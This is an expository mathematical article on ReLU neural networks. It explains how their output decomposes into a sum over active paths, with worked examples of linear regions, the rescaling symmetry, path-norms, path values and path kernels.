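# ReLU networks as sums over active paths, path-norms, and their use in analysing transformer circuits

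## ReLU networks, linear regions and rescaling

An artificial neural network computes a function by passing numbers through many simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

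One can write the output of a ReLU network exactly as a sum over paths, each a route through the units from one input to one output. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, the learning theorists Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) asked whether the size of the weights alone, whatever the number of units, can limit a network's capacity, meaning roughly the variety of data that networks of its kind can fit. One of their measures of weight size is computed over paths, and the measures derived from it are called path-norms. *What Survives of Path Norms?*, a retrospective paper, acknowledges that bounds based on these norms are often still several orders of magnitude too large, and argues that their lasting value is in the underlying path representation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used paths for interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations a trained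 model performs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, they expanded small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, into sums of end-to-end paths to study each term separately.

### Units, edges and gates

The units of a feed-forward network form a directed graph without cycles: signals travel along edges in one direction, and no sequence of edges leads back to its start. Units with no incoming edges are the inputs, and they hold the coordinates of the input $x$. Units with no outgoing edges are the outputs. Every edge from a unit $u$ to a unit $v$ carries a weight $w_{u\to v}$, and every unit except the inputs carries a bias $b_v$. A hidden unit, one that is neither input nor output, computes

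$$v(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_v+\sum_{u\to v} w_{u\to v}\,u(x)\Big),$$

and an output unit computes the same sum without the ReLU. The quantity inside the brackets is the unit's pre-activation.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, work with general graphs of this sort because they cover much more than a plain stack of layers. A skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers, is an extra edge. To include biases, Neyshabur and colleagues mention that one can add a unit whose output is always 1 and treat each bias as the weight on an edge from it. A path can then start at a bias as well as at an input.

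ReLU is also a multiplication. For every $z$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=g\,z,\qquad g=1 \text{ if } z>0,\quad g=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The factor $g$ is the unit's gate. (At $z=0$ either value of $g$ gives the same output, and authors differ on which to choose.) Everything else in the network is addition and multiplication by constants, so all of its nonlinearity comes from the gates' dependence on the input.

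The smallest ReLU network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, write it as $f(x)=u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(vx+w)$, with incoming weight $v$, bias $w$ and outgoing weight $u$. Let $u=3$, $v=2$ and $w=-2$. The pre-activation $2x-2$ is positive exactly when $x>1$. When $x\le 1$, the gate and the output are both 0. When $x>1$, the gate is 1 and the output is $3(2x-2)=6x-6$, whose slope is the product $uv=6$ and whose constant term is the product $uw=-6$. The graph therefore has two straight pieces that meet in a kink at $x=1$.

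### Activation patterns and linear regions

A second hidden unit brings a second kink. Take

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The first unit switches on at 0 and the second at 1, and the two kinks cut the line into three pieces.

| Inputs | Gates of units 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x\le 0$ | 0, 0 | $0$ |
| $0<x\le 1$ | 1, 0 | $x$ |
| $x>1$ | 1, 1 | $x-2(x-1)=2-x$ |

The network's activation pattern at an input is the list of all its gates for that input. Two gates allow four patterns, but the pattern 0, 1 never occurs here, because any number above 1 is also above 0. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, and on each region the network is a single linear function (strictly an affine one, since biases add a constant).

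The same thing happens in a network with many layers, and matrices make it easy to see. Let $W_\ell$ hold the weights that enter layer $\ell$, and let $D_\ell$ be a matrix with the gates of hidden layer $\ell$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $D_\ell$ keeps the signals of the units that are on and erases the others, which is exactly the effect of the ReLUs in that layer. For a network of $L$ layers without biases, every input in a given region therefore has the output

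$$f(x)=W_L\,D_{L-1}\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1\,x .$$

A bias enters partway through and passes only through the matrices that come after it. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, write out the constant that results, which in the present notation is

$$b_L+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} W_L D_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots W_{\ell+1}D_\ell\, b_\ell .$$

In the two-unit example, both gates are on for $x>1$, so $D_1$ is the identity matrix. The product $W_2D_1W_1$ is $1-2=-1$ and the bias term is $(-2)\cdot(-1)=2$, so the output is $2-x$, as in the table. Like the output, each hidden ReLU computes a fixed linear function within a region, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes.

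Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a deeper case, with two inputs $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&-1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $x=1$, $y=2$, the pre-activations of the first layer are 1, 2 and −2, so its gates are 1, 1, 0. The second layer receives 1, 2 and 0, and its gates are also 1, 1, 0. Multiplying out $W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1$ gives the row $(-1,\ 0)$. The output is therefore $-x$ for every input with this gate pattern, which is the region where $x$ is positive and $y$ is larger than $x$.

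Six gates allow 64 patterns, of which seven occur in this network. Two of the seven occur only along half-lines, and the other five fill areas of the plane. The network computes only three different linear functions, $0$, $-x$ and $-y$, because three of the five areas share the function $-y$. The number of linear regions could therefore be seven, five or three, depending on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, some based on the patterns and some on the function, and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that a set of inputs with one pattern is always convex, while a linear piece of the function need not be. One piece can include many patterns, for instance where the ReLUs switch off an entire layer.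 A sum over paths depends on which units are on, so here a linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, even if a neighbouring set has the same function.

The maximum possible number of linear regions differs greatly from the number networks have in practice. With one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off across a hyperplane (a point on a line, or a line in a plane). *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) therefore treats counting regions as counting the pieces into which hyperplanes split space. In $n$ dimensions, $m$ hyperplanes in general position create $\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}$ pieces, which gives three for two units on a line and four for two units in a plane. In deeper layers, the boundaries bend where they meet the boundary of an earlier unit, which allows far more regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural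 Networks* (2014) proved that the maximum grows exponentially with depth.

Real networks stay well below that maximum. Hanin and Rolnick proved, under reasonable assumptions on gradients and biases, that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most about $(T N)^{n}/n!$, where $N$ is the number of units, $n$ the input dimension and $T$ a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. They also trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted regions in planes through the input space. The count began near $N^2/2$, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20 units, and changed little during training. Stargalla and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can count the regions exactly, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

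A network uses the same weights in every region. The matrices for two regions differ only in the zeros and ones of the $D_\ell$, so the linear pieces cannot vary independently of each other, as Alexandr and Montúfar stress.

### The rescaling symmetry

The weights determine the function, but the function does not determine the weights. For any positive number $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

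because multiplying $z$ by $c$ leaves its sign, and hence the gate, as it was. A negative $c$ would flip the sign, and the identity would fail. Now pick one hidden unit and multiply all its incoming weights and its bias by $c$. Its pre-activation becomes $c$ times as large, and so does its output. Divide all its outgoing weights by $c$, and the units that come after it receive exactly what they received before. The network's function has not changed, and neither has any gate.

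One can do this at every hidden unit at once, with a separate factor for each. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give the general rule, with a factor $\lambda_v>0$ for each hidden unit $v$ and $\lambda_v=1$ for inputs and outputs:

$$w_{u\to v}\ \mapsto\ \frac{\lambda_v}{\lambda_u}\,w_{u\to v},\qquad b_v\ \mapsto\ \lambda_v\,b_v .$$

Rescaling the earlier one-unit network with $c=1000$ turns $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ into $0.003\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2000x-2000)$. Both are zero up to $x=1$ and equal to $6x-6$ beyond it, but the sum of the squared weights and bias rises from 17 to about eight million.

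Each setting of the weights thus belongs to a continuous family of equivalent settings, with one free positive factor per hidden unit. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls this family the scale orbit. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling symmetry fails for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, whereas reordering the units within a layer preserves the network's function for any activation function.

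### Why measures on raw weights are suspect

Any quantity that changes under rescaling is a flawed measure of how complex a network's function is, and a flawed predictor of how well the network will do on new data, because it gives different values to networks that compute the same function. For example, the two one-unit networks above make identical predictions on all data, yet the sum of squared weights is nearly half a million times as large for one as for the other.

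In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to challenge a popular conjecture that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. They took a minimum of a network with one hidden layer, multiplied the first layer's weights by $\alpha$ and divided the second layer's by $\alpha$. This leaves the network's predictions, and therefore its error, unchanged. But the second derivatives of the error, which measure curvature, grow by a factor of $\alpha^2$ for the second layer's weights and shrink by the same factor for the first layer's. Choosing $\alpha$ suitably can therefore make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp. They also considered another definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the error stays nearly constant. This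 volume is infinite at every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers, so it cannot be used to rank these minima.

More recent methods, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, have the same weakness. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error on new data using a term that measures how far a distribution over the trained weights lies from a distribution chosen before training. For the network $w_2\max(w_1x,0)$, Rouchouse and colleagues show that rescaling by a large $\lambda$ makes this term grow like $\lambda^2$ without changing the predictions. They then searched for the best rescaling before computing the bound, on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance term typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, so part of the bound's looseness had come from the choice of weights to represent the function. Some bounds dropped below 1, the point at which they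 become informative, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

The objection is limited because training does depend on the raw weights. At $x=2$, the derivative of the output with respect to the outgoing weight is 2 in the first one-unit network and 2,000 in the second, where that weight is a thousand times smaller. A gradient step that changes the first network slightly can ruin the second. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) observed this effect in networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. They made 2,000 random draws from the hidden units and rescaled each unit drawn by ten times a random factor, which left the starting function unchanged. Ordinary gradient training then did so much worse that in many cases its error curves fell outside the range of their plots. A measure on raw weights may therefore carry some information about how training went, and may even track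 performance among networks trained in one standard way. But it remains an arbitrary description of the function unless it accounts for rescaling.

One remedy is to take the smallest value of the measure over all rescalings. Another is to build the measure from quantities that rescaling cannot change. The one-unit network has two such quantities, $uv$ and $uw$, because the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel in each product. The weights in $uv$ lie along the path from the input to the output, and those in $uw$ lie along the path from the bias to the output.

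## The output as a sum over active paths

The products $uv$ and $uw$ in the one-unit network are path values. A path value is the product of the weights along a path, with a bias counted as a weight. Larger networks have many path values, which together with the gates determine the output exactly. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues wrote a ReLU network's output as a sum over active paths in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014). The derivation below follows *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017).

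### Multiplying out the gated product

Take a network with two hidden layers, one output and no biases. Let $z^{(1)}_j$ and $z^{(2)}_k$ be the pre-activations in the two hidden layers, and $g^{(1)}_j$ and $g^{(2)}_k$ the gates. Since a ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by its gate,

$$f(x)=\sum_k (W_3)_k\,g^{(2)}_k z^{(2)}_k,\qquad z^{(2)}_k=\sum_j (W_2)_{kj}\,g^{(1)}_j z^{(1)}_j,\qquad z^{(1)}_j=\sum_i (W_1)_{ji}\,x_i .$$

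Now substitute the expression for $z^{(1)}_j$ into the one for $z^{(2)}_k$, and the result into the output. The distributive law turns the nested sums into a single sum, with one term for every choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j,k} x_i\;\cdot\; g^{(1)}_j g^{(2)}_k\;\cdot\;(W_1)_{ji}(W_2)_{kj}(W_3)_k .$$

Each choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$ is one path: it starts at input $i$ and passes through unit $j$ of the first hidden layer and unit $k$ of the second. The product of the weights is the path value. The product of the gates is the path activity, which is 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 if any of them is off. A further layer adds one more sum, one more gate and one more weight, and the argument repeats. For any depth, therefore,

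$$f(x)=\sum_{p} x_{p_0}\,a_p(x)\,\phi_p ,$$

where $p$ runs over all paths to the output, $x_{p_0}$ is the input coordinate at which $p$ starts, $a_p(x)$ is its activity and $\phi_p$ its value. A network with several outputs has one such sum for each.

The list of all path values is the path vector $\Phi$, which recent papers call the path-lifting. It depends only on the weights, whereas the activities also depend on the input. Rescaling leaves the path values unchanged, as it does $uv$ and $uw$, because every path through a hidden unit contains one of its incoming and one of its outgoing weights. Different weights can therefore have the same path vector, which is why Gonon and colleagues avoid an older name for it, "embedding".

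### An example with eight paths

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, one output and no biases:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The units of the first hidden layer are $u_1$ and $u_2$, and those of the second are $v_1$ and $v_2$. For the input $(2,1)$, the pre-activations of $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both 3, and those of $v_1$ and $v_2$ are $2\cdot3-3=3$ and $3+3=6$. All four units are on, and the output is $3-6=-3$. For the input $(1,3)$, $u_1$ has pre-activation 4, but $u_2$ has pre-activation $2-3=-1$ and is off. The values of $v_1$ and $v_2$ are then 8 and 4, and the output is $8-4=4$.

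The table lists all the paths. The last two columns both give each path's term in the sum, which is the path's value times its input coordinate if the path is active.

| Path | Weights | Path value | Term at (2, 1) | Term at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1\to u_1\to v_1\to$ output | $1\cdot 2\cdot 1$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| $x_1\to u_1\to v_2\to$ output | $1\cdot 1\cdot(-1)$ | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| $x_1\to u_2\to v_1\to$ output | $2\cdot(-1)\cdot 1$ | −2 | −4 | off |
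| $x_1\to u_2\to v_2\to$ output | $2\cdot 1\cdot(-1)$ | −2 | −4 | off |
| $x_2\to u_1\to v_1\to$ output | $1\cdot 2\cdot 1$ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| $x_2\to u_1\to v_2\to$ output | $1\cdot 1\cdot(-1)$ | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| $x_2\to u_2\to v_1\to$ output | $(-1)\cdot(-1)\cdot 1$ | 1 | 1 | off |
| $x_2\to u_2\to v_2\to$ output | $(-1)\cdot 1\cdot(-1)$ | 1 | 1 | off |
| Sum | | | −3 | 4 |

At $(2,1)$ all eight paths are active. The values of the four paths from $x_1$ sum to −3 and those of the four from $x_2$ sum to 3, so the network computes $-3x_1+3x_2$ on this linear region. At $(1,3)$ the four paths through $u_2$ are inactive. The remaining two paths from each input have values 2 and −1, so the function becomes $x_1+x_2$.

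### Biases, skip connections and pooling

For a path that starts at a bias, Gonon and colleagues define the value as the bias times the weights after it, and use 1 in place of an input coordinate. The path's activity includes the gate of the unit that has the bias. Suppose that $u_2$ in the example has a bias of 2. At $(1,3)$ its pre-activation rises from −1 to 1, so it switches on. The bias adds two paths, through $v_1$ and $v_2$, with values $2\cdot(-1)\cdot1=-2$ and $2\cdot1\cdot(-1)=-2$. The eight old paths are all active again and contribute $-3\cdot1+3\cdot3=6$, so the output is $6-4=2$. If every unit except the inputs had a bias, there would be seven bias paths: four from the first hidden layer, two from the second and one of length zero at the output, which is always active.

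Skip connections create shorter paths. An edge of weight 5 from $x_1$ to the output would add a path of value 5 with no gates on it, so the output would gain a term $5x_1$ for every input. An edge from $u_2$ to the output would add two paths, one from each input, that depend only on the gate of $u_2$.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several incoming signals. Each incoming edge has its own gate, which is 1 for the edge that carries the largest signal and 0 for the others. A max-pooling unit therefore always keeps exactly one incoming edge, whereas a ReLU keeps all of them or none. If signals tie for largest, Gonon and colleagues keep whichever comes first in a fixed order. Average-pooling needs no gate, since it is a weighted sum with equal weights. Batch normalization, which rescales and shifts signals, needs none either once training has ended, because it is then an affine step. The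 framework therefore covers most standard image networks, though not the attention mechanism of transformers.

With so many kinds of path, it is easier to prove the formula unit by unit than to multiply out matrices. Write the gate on the edge from $u$ to $v$ as $g_{u\to v}$. For a ReLU unit, all these gates equal the unit's own gate $g_v$; for a max-pooling unit, $g_v=1$. In both cases,

$$v(x)=g_v\,b_v+\sum_{u\to v} g_{u\to v}\,w_{u\to v}\,u(x).$$

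The formula holds at an input, where the only path has length zero and value 1. Suppose it holds for every unit $u$ that feeds $v$, so that each signal $u(x)$ is a sum over the paths that end at $u$. Multiplying this sum by $w_{u\to v}$ and $g_{u\to v}$ extends each path by the edge $u\to v$ and updates its value and activity accordingly. The only other path that ends at $v$ is $v$ alone, which supplies the bias term. The formula therefore holds at $v$ and, by induction along the order of the graph, at every unit, including hidden units.

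### Slopes, and the gradient times the input

The sum over paths equals the network's output exactly, for any input and any weights. Within a linear region, the set of active paths does not change, so the slope of the output with respect to $x_i$ is the sum of the values of the active paths that start at $x_i$.

For a ReLU network without biases, this leads to an unusual property. Each gate is constant except at the boundaries between regions, which have zero volume, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Differentiating the sum over paths therefore treats the activities as constants:

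$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{p\,:\,p_0=i} a_p(x)\,\phi_p .$$

Multiplying each partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ by $x_i$ and adding over all inputs gives the original sum, so the output equals the gradient times the input, $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$. At $(2,1)$ in the example, this gives $-3\cdot2+3\cdot1=-3$. The equality does not hold for most functions. For $x^2$, the gradient times the input is $2x^2$, twice the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the equality differently, using the fact that scaling the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number scales the output by the same number.

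With biases, the gradient times the input covers only the paths that start at inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret add the paths that start at biases and write the output as $\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b$, where $b$ lists all the biases. The second term can be the whole output, so an explanation that credits only the input coordinates can miss a large part of it. One of their examples is $f(x)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$ with $a=b=1$. At $x=2$ the hidden unit is off and the gradient with respect to $x$ is zero, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias $a$. In practical networks, they found that the constants hidden in batch normalization were often much larger than the explicit biases.

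A similar equality holds for the weights. Each path in a bias-free layered network uses one weight from each weight matrix, so if we multiply every weight by the derivative of the output with respect to it and add up the results, each active path counts once per matrix. The sum is therefore the output times the number of weight matrices, which is $3\cdot(-3)=-9$ for the example at $(2,1)$. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) proves both this equality and the one for inputs.

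### Why the network is still not linear

The set of active paths changes with the input, so the network as a whole is not linear. Adding the inputs $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$ gives $(3,4)$, where all eight paths are active and the output is $-9+12=3$. A linear function would have returned $-3+4=1$.

The weights that form the path values also set the gates, so the path values and the activities cannot vary independently. For the input $(1,3)$ again, raising the weight from $x_2$ to $u_2$ from −1 to −0.5 raises the pre-activation of $u_2$ from −1 to 0.5. The unit switches on, four paths become active at once, and the output falls from 4 to 3. With the gates held fixed, the output would have stayed at 4, because every path through that weight was off before the change.

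Gradient training has no direct information about such switches. As Kawaguchi and colleagues observe, the derivative of the gates with respect to the weights is also zero almost everywhere, so each gradient step follows the effect of the weights on the path values and ignores their effect on the gates. The gates change anyway, as a side effect of the step. (This led them to an experiment in which one set of weights controls the gates and another forms the path values.)

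Choromanska and colleagues removed the dependence by assumption. They assumed that path activities were random and unrelated to the inputs, that every path had the same probability of being active, and that the inputs on different paths were independent. With some further assumptions, the training error took the form of a spin-glass model, which physicists use for magnets with irregularly aligned spins, so existing results about the minima of such models applied. They acknowledged that the assumptions might be unrealistic. In the eight-path network, for example, the activities depend on one another, because the four paths through $u_2$ switch on and off together, and on the weights and the input, which determine when those paths switch.

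Without such assumptions, only a local statement remains true. For any finite set of inputs, almost every setting of the weights has a neighbourhood in which the network's outputs on those inputs are a linear function of the path vector (Verbockhaven, 2026, *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*). The neighbourhood ends where a gate flips for one of the inputs. Even within it, the outputs are not linear in the weights, because each path value is a product of weights.

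### Counting paths and adding them up

In a layered network without biases or skip connections, a path to a given output consists of one input and one unit from each hidden layer, so the number of paths is the input dimension times the product of the hidden widths, $n_0n_1\cdots n_{L-1}$. The example has $2\cdot2\cdot2=8$ paths, fewer than its ten weights, but only because the network is so small. A network that receives the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and has two hidden layers of 4,000 units each has about 19 million weights and 12.5 billion paths to each output. A third hidden layer of the same width would nearly double the number of weights and multiply the number of paths by 4,000.

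An ordinary forward pass nevertheless computes the whole sum without listing the paths. When it reaches a unit $v$, the signal from each earlier unit $u$ is already the sum over all active paths that end at $u$. Multiplying that signal by $w_{u\to v}$ extends all of those paths to $v$ at once. The forward pass uses each weight once per input, so the amount of computation grows with the number of weights.

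This works for any sum over paths whose terms are each a product of one factor per edge, because one can replace the weights with those factors. To count the active paths at $(1,3)$, one records the gates, sets every weight and every input to 1, and runs the network with the gates held fixed. The units $u_1$ and $u_2$ then compute 2 and 0, $v_1$ and $v_2$ compute 2 each, and the output is 4, the number of active paths in the table. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that a single pass with squared weights, inputs of 1 and no ReLUs adds up the squares of all path values, which is how one computes a path-norm.

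The path vector is impractical to compute for all but small networks. Verbockhaven remarks that it is rarely used in practice for this reason, and that researchers generally compute only summaries of it, such as its dimension and norm.

### Paths through one unit and around it

To study one unit, one can sort the active paths by whether they pass through it. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, shows that if unit $j$ is on, the output is

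$$f(x)=z_j(x)\,\sigma_{j\to\mathrm{out}}(x)+\sigma_{-j}(x).$$

Here $z_j$ is the unit's pre-activation, the sum of everything that reaches it. The factor $\sigma_{j\to\mathrm{out}}$ is the sum of the weight products along all active paths from $j$ to the output. The last term, $\sigma_{-j}$, is the sum over the active paths that avoid $j$, and it equals the output when $j$ is off.

At the input $(2,1)$, the pre-activation of $u_2$ is 3. The routes from $u_2$ to the output have weight products $(-1)\cdot1$ and $1\cdot(-1)$, which sum to −2, so the paths through $u_2$ contribute $3\cdot(-2)=-6$. The other paths contribute 3, and the total is −3, as before.

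Balduzzi used the split to study training. With everything else fixed, the output is an affine function of one active unit's incoming weights, so a convex error measure is convex in those weights, though not in all the weights together. The convexity holds only while the gates after the unit stay fixed, and a large enough change in the unit's weights can flip them. Balduzzi then treated the units as players in a game who take part only when they are on, and derived rates at which training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes.

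The same limit applies to removing a unit. At the input $(3,-2)$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ have values 1 and 8, $v_1$ is off, $v_2$ has value 9, and the output is −9. The only active paths that avoid $u_2$ run through $u_1$ and $v_2$, and they contribute −1. But if we delete $u_2$ and run the network again, $v_1$ receives 2 and switches on, $v_2$ receives 1, and the output is $2-1=1$. So $\sigma_{-j}$ is the contribution of the active paths that avoid unit $j$ in the original network, and it can differ even in sign from the output of the network without that unit.

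Each path through a unit consists of a route into the unit and a route out of it, and every route in can join every route out. The path's value is the product of the two routes' values, as *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) states in general form. Path activities factor in the same way. For $u_2$, the routes in have values 2 and −1 and the routes out have values −1 and −1, so the four path values are −2, −2, 1 and 1.

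Path values are therefore not independent. In *G-SGD*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) give the smallest case, a hidden unit with two incoming and two outgoing weights. Its path values are $\phi_1=w_1w_3$, $\phi_2=w_1w_4$, $\phi_3=w_2w_3$ and $\phi_4=w_2w_4$, so $\phi_4=\phi_2\phi_3/\phi_1$, and any three determine the fourth. They found that the number of independent path values is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. The rescaling symmetry explains this count, since each hidden unit gives one way to change the weights without changing any path value.

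Verbockhaven gives an elementary proof for general ReLU graphs. Taking logarithms of absolute values turns each product of weights into a sum, so a matrix can describe the dependence. It has a row for each path, a column for each weight, and a 1 wherever the path uses the weight. For $d$ weights and $h$ hidden units, this matrix has rank $d-h$. When no weight is zero, the matrix of derivatives of the path values with respect to the weights has the same rank. In the eight-path network the rank is $10-4=6$, two fewer than the number of paths. The two missing dimensions correspond to two constraints like that of Meng and colleagues, one for the paths through $u_1$ and one for the paths through $u_2$.

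### What a network can produce under a fixed pattern

The path values constrain one another, so the outputs do too. Alexandr and Montúfar ask which outputs a ReLU network can produce on given inputs when its weights vary but its activation pattern is fixed. Let $M$ be the matrix of slopes on the region, with a row for each output and a column for each input coordinate. Each entry of $M$ is the sum of the values of the active paths from that input coordinate to that output. Units that are off appear in none of these sums, so the network behaves like a smaller linear network containing only the units that are on.

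One of their examples has three inputs, hidden layers of two, two and three units, and three outputs. Twelve paths join each input to each output. When two units are active in the first hidden layer and one in each of the others, only two of each twelve paths are active, and the network is equivalent to a linear one with hidden widths 2, 1 and 1. All the active paths pass through a single unit in the second hidden layer, so the rows of $M$ are multiples of one another. In general, the rank of $M$ is at most $r$, the smallest number of active units in any hidden layer.

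This restricts what the network can compute. In a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases, where only one hidden unit is on, the outputs for a single data point can be anything. For two data points with the same pattern, the output vectors must be proportional, because both are multiples of the active unit's outgoing weights. If the vectors are $(y_{11},y_{21})$ and $(y_{12},y_{22})$, then $y_{11}y_{22}-y_{12}y_{21}=0$. For larger datasets and larger networks without biases, Alexandr and Montúfar list a full set of such equations for a single pattern. Some are linear and come from linear dependencies among the data points; the others have degree $r+1$ and come from the limit on the rank. With three inputs, two hidden units of which one is on, two outputs and four data points in general position, there are two linear equations and three quadratic ones. Outputs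 that satisfy the equations may still be impossible, because the weights must also satisfy inequalities that give each pre-activation the sign the pattern requires.

The slope matrices of data points with different patterns also constrain each other. In a network with one hidden layer, let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the slope matrices for two patterns. A unit that is on in both patterns contributes the same paths to each matrix, and these cancel in $M_1-M_2$. The rank of the difference is therefore at most the number of units whose gates differ. For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, Alexandr and Montúfar consider the patterns 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1, which differ in two gates. The two matrices have 32 entries in total, but the possible pairs form a set of dimension 26. They conjecture that, with one hidden layer and two patterns, every equation linking the two matrices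 follows from rank limits of this kind.

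## What the on/off pattern of the gates contains

Training changes both the path values and the path activities in the sum over paths, and either could hold most of what the network has learned.

### Gates as random switches

The spin-glass analysis by Choromanska and colleagues, with its random path activities, left the gates no part in learning. If $\rho$ is the probability that a path is active, averaging the output over the random activities gives

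$$\rho\sum_p x_{p_0}\phi_p=\rho\,W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\,x,$$

which is $\rho$ times the output of the same network with every gate on. For the eight-path network this average is $\rho(-3x_1+3x_2)$ at every input, although the real network computes $x_1+x_2$ around $(1,3)$. Random gates therefore average out the changes of slope that make a ReLU network more than a linear one.

Under this assumption, above a certain error, the number of local minima falls exponentially as the error rises, so bad minima are rare. But *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) objects that real path activities depend on the input, and *On the energy landscape of deep networks* (2015) notes that they also depend on each other. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the assumptions as very strong. It extends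 the calculation beyond ReLU to test the approach, and finds both strengths and weaknesses.

De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, also start from the path formula but do not use random gates. They show that gradient training couples the weights entering a unit to those leaving it, so that strongly connected units form channels from input to output. Their theory predicts these channels whatever the training data, and they observed them on four small datasets. Visible structure in the weights therefore does not necessarily come from what the network learned from its data.

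### Path features and the path kernel

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separated the two factors and studied the gates by themselves. For each path, they multiply the activity by the input coordinate at which the path starts. The list of these products is the neural path feature of the input:

$$\psi_p(x)=x_{p_0}\,a_p(x).$$

Their neural path value is the path vector $\Phi$, so the output is the inner product of $\psi(x)$ and $\Phi$.

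The inner product of two inputs' path features is the path kernel. (A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are; a kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples.) Written out, it is

$$K(x,x')=\sum_p x_{p_0}x'_{p_0}\,a_p(x)\,a_p(x').$$

Only paths that are active for both inputs contribute. In a fully connected layered network without biases, the same number of shared active paths starts at every input coordinate, because each coordinate feeds every unit of the first hidden layer. If $\Lambda(x,x')$ is that number, it comes out of the sum as a common factor:

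$$K(x,x')=(x\cdot x')\,\Lambda(x,x').$$

One can check the formula on the eight-path network. In the order of the earlier table, the path features of $(2,1)$ are 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, and those of $(1,3)$ are 1, 1, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. Their inner product is $2+2+3+3=10$. The formula also gives $5\cdot2=10$, because the inputs have inner product $2\cdot1+1\cdot3=5$ and share two active paths per input coordinate, the ones through $u_1$. The kernel of each input with itself is 20, so the cosine similarity of the path features is $10/20=0.5$. For the raw inputs it is about 0.71, so the gates make these two inputs less alike.

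The number of shared paths is the product, over the hidden layers, of the number of units that are on for both inputs. In the example this is $1\cdot2=2$. *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) uses this product to rewrite the kernel. Because the counts multiply, small differences in each layer compound into a large difference in paths. If two inputs share half of their active units in each of four hidden layers, they share only one sixteenth of their active paths.

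In one idealized case, the path kernel determines what a network learns, even though it contains no path values. Gradient training on one example also changes the network's output for other examples, and the neural tangent kernel measures by how much. For any two inputs, it is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. In extremely wide networks this kernel hardly changes during training, so training is equivalent to a kernel method.

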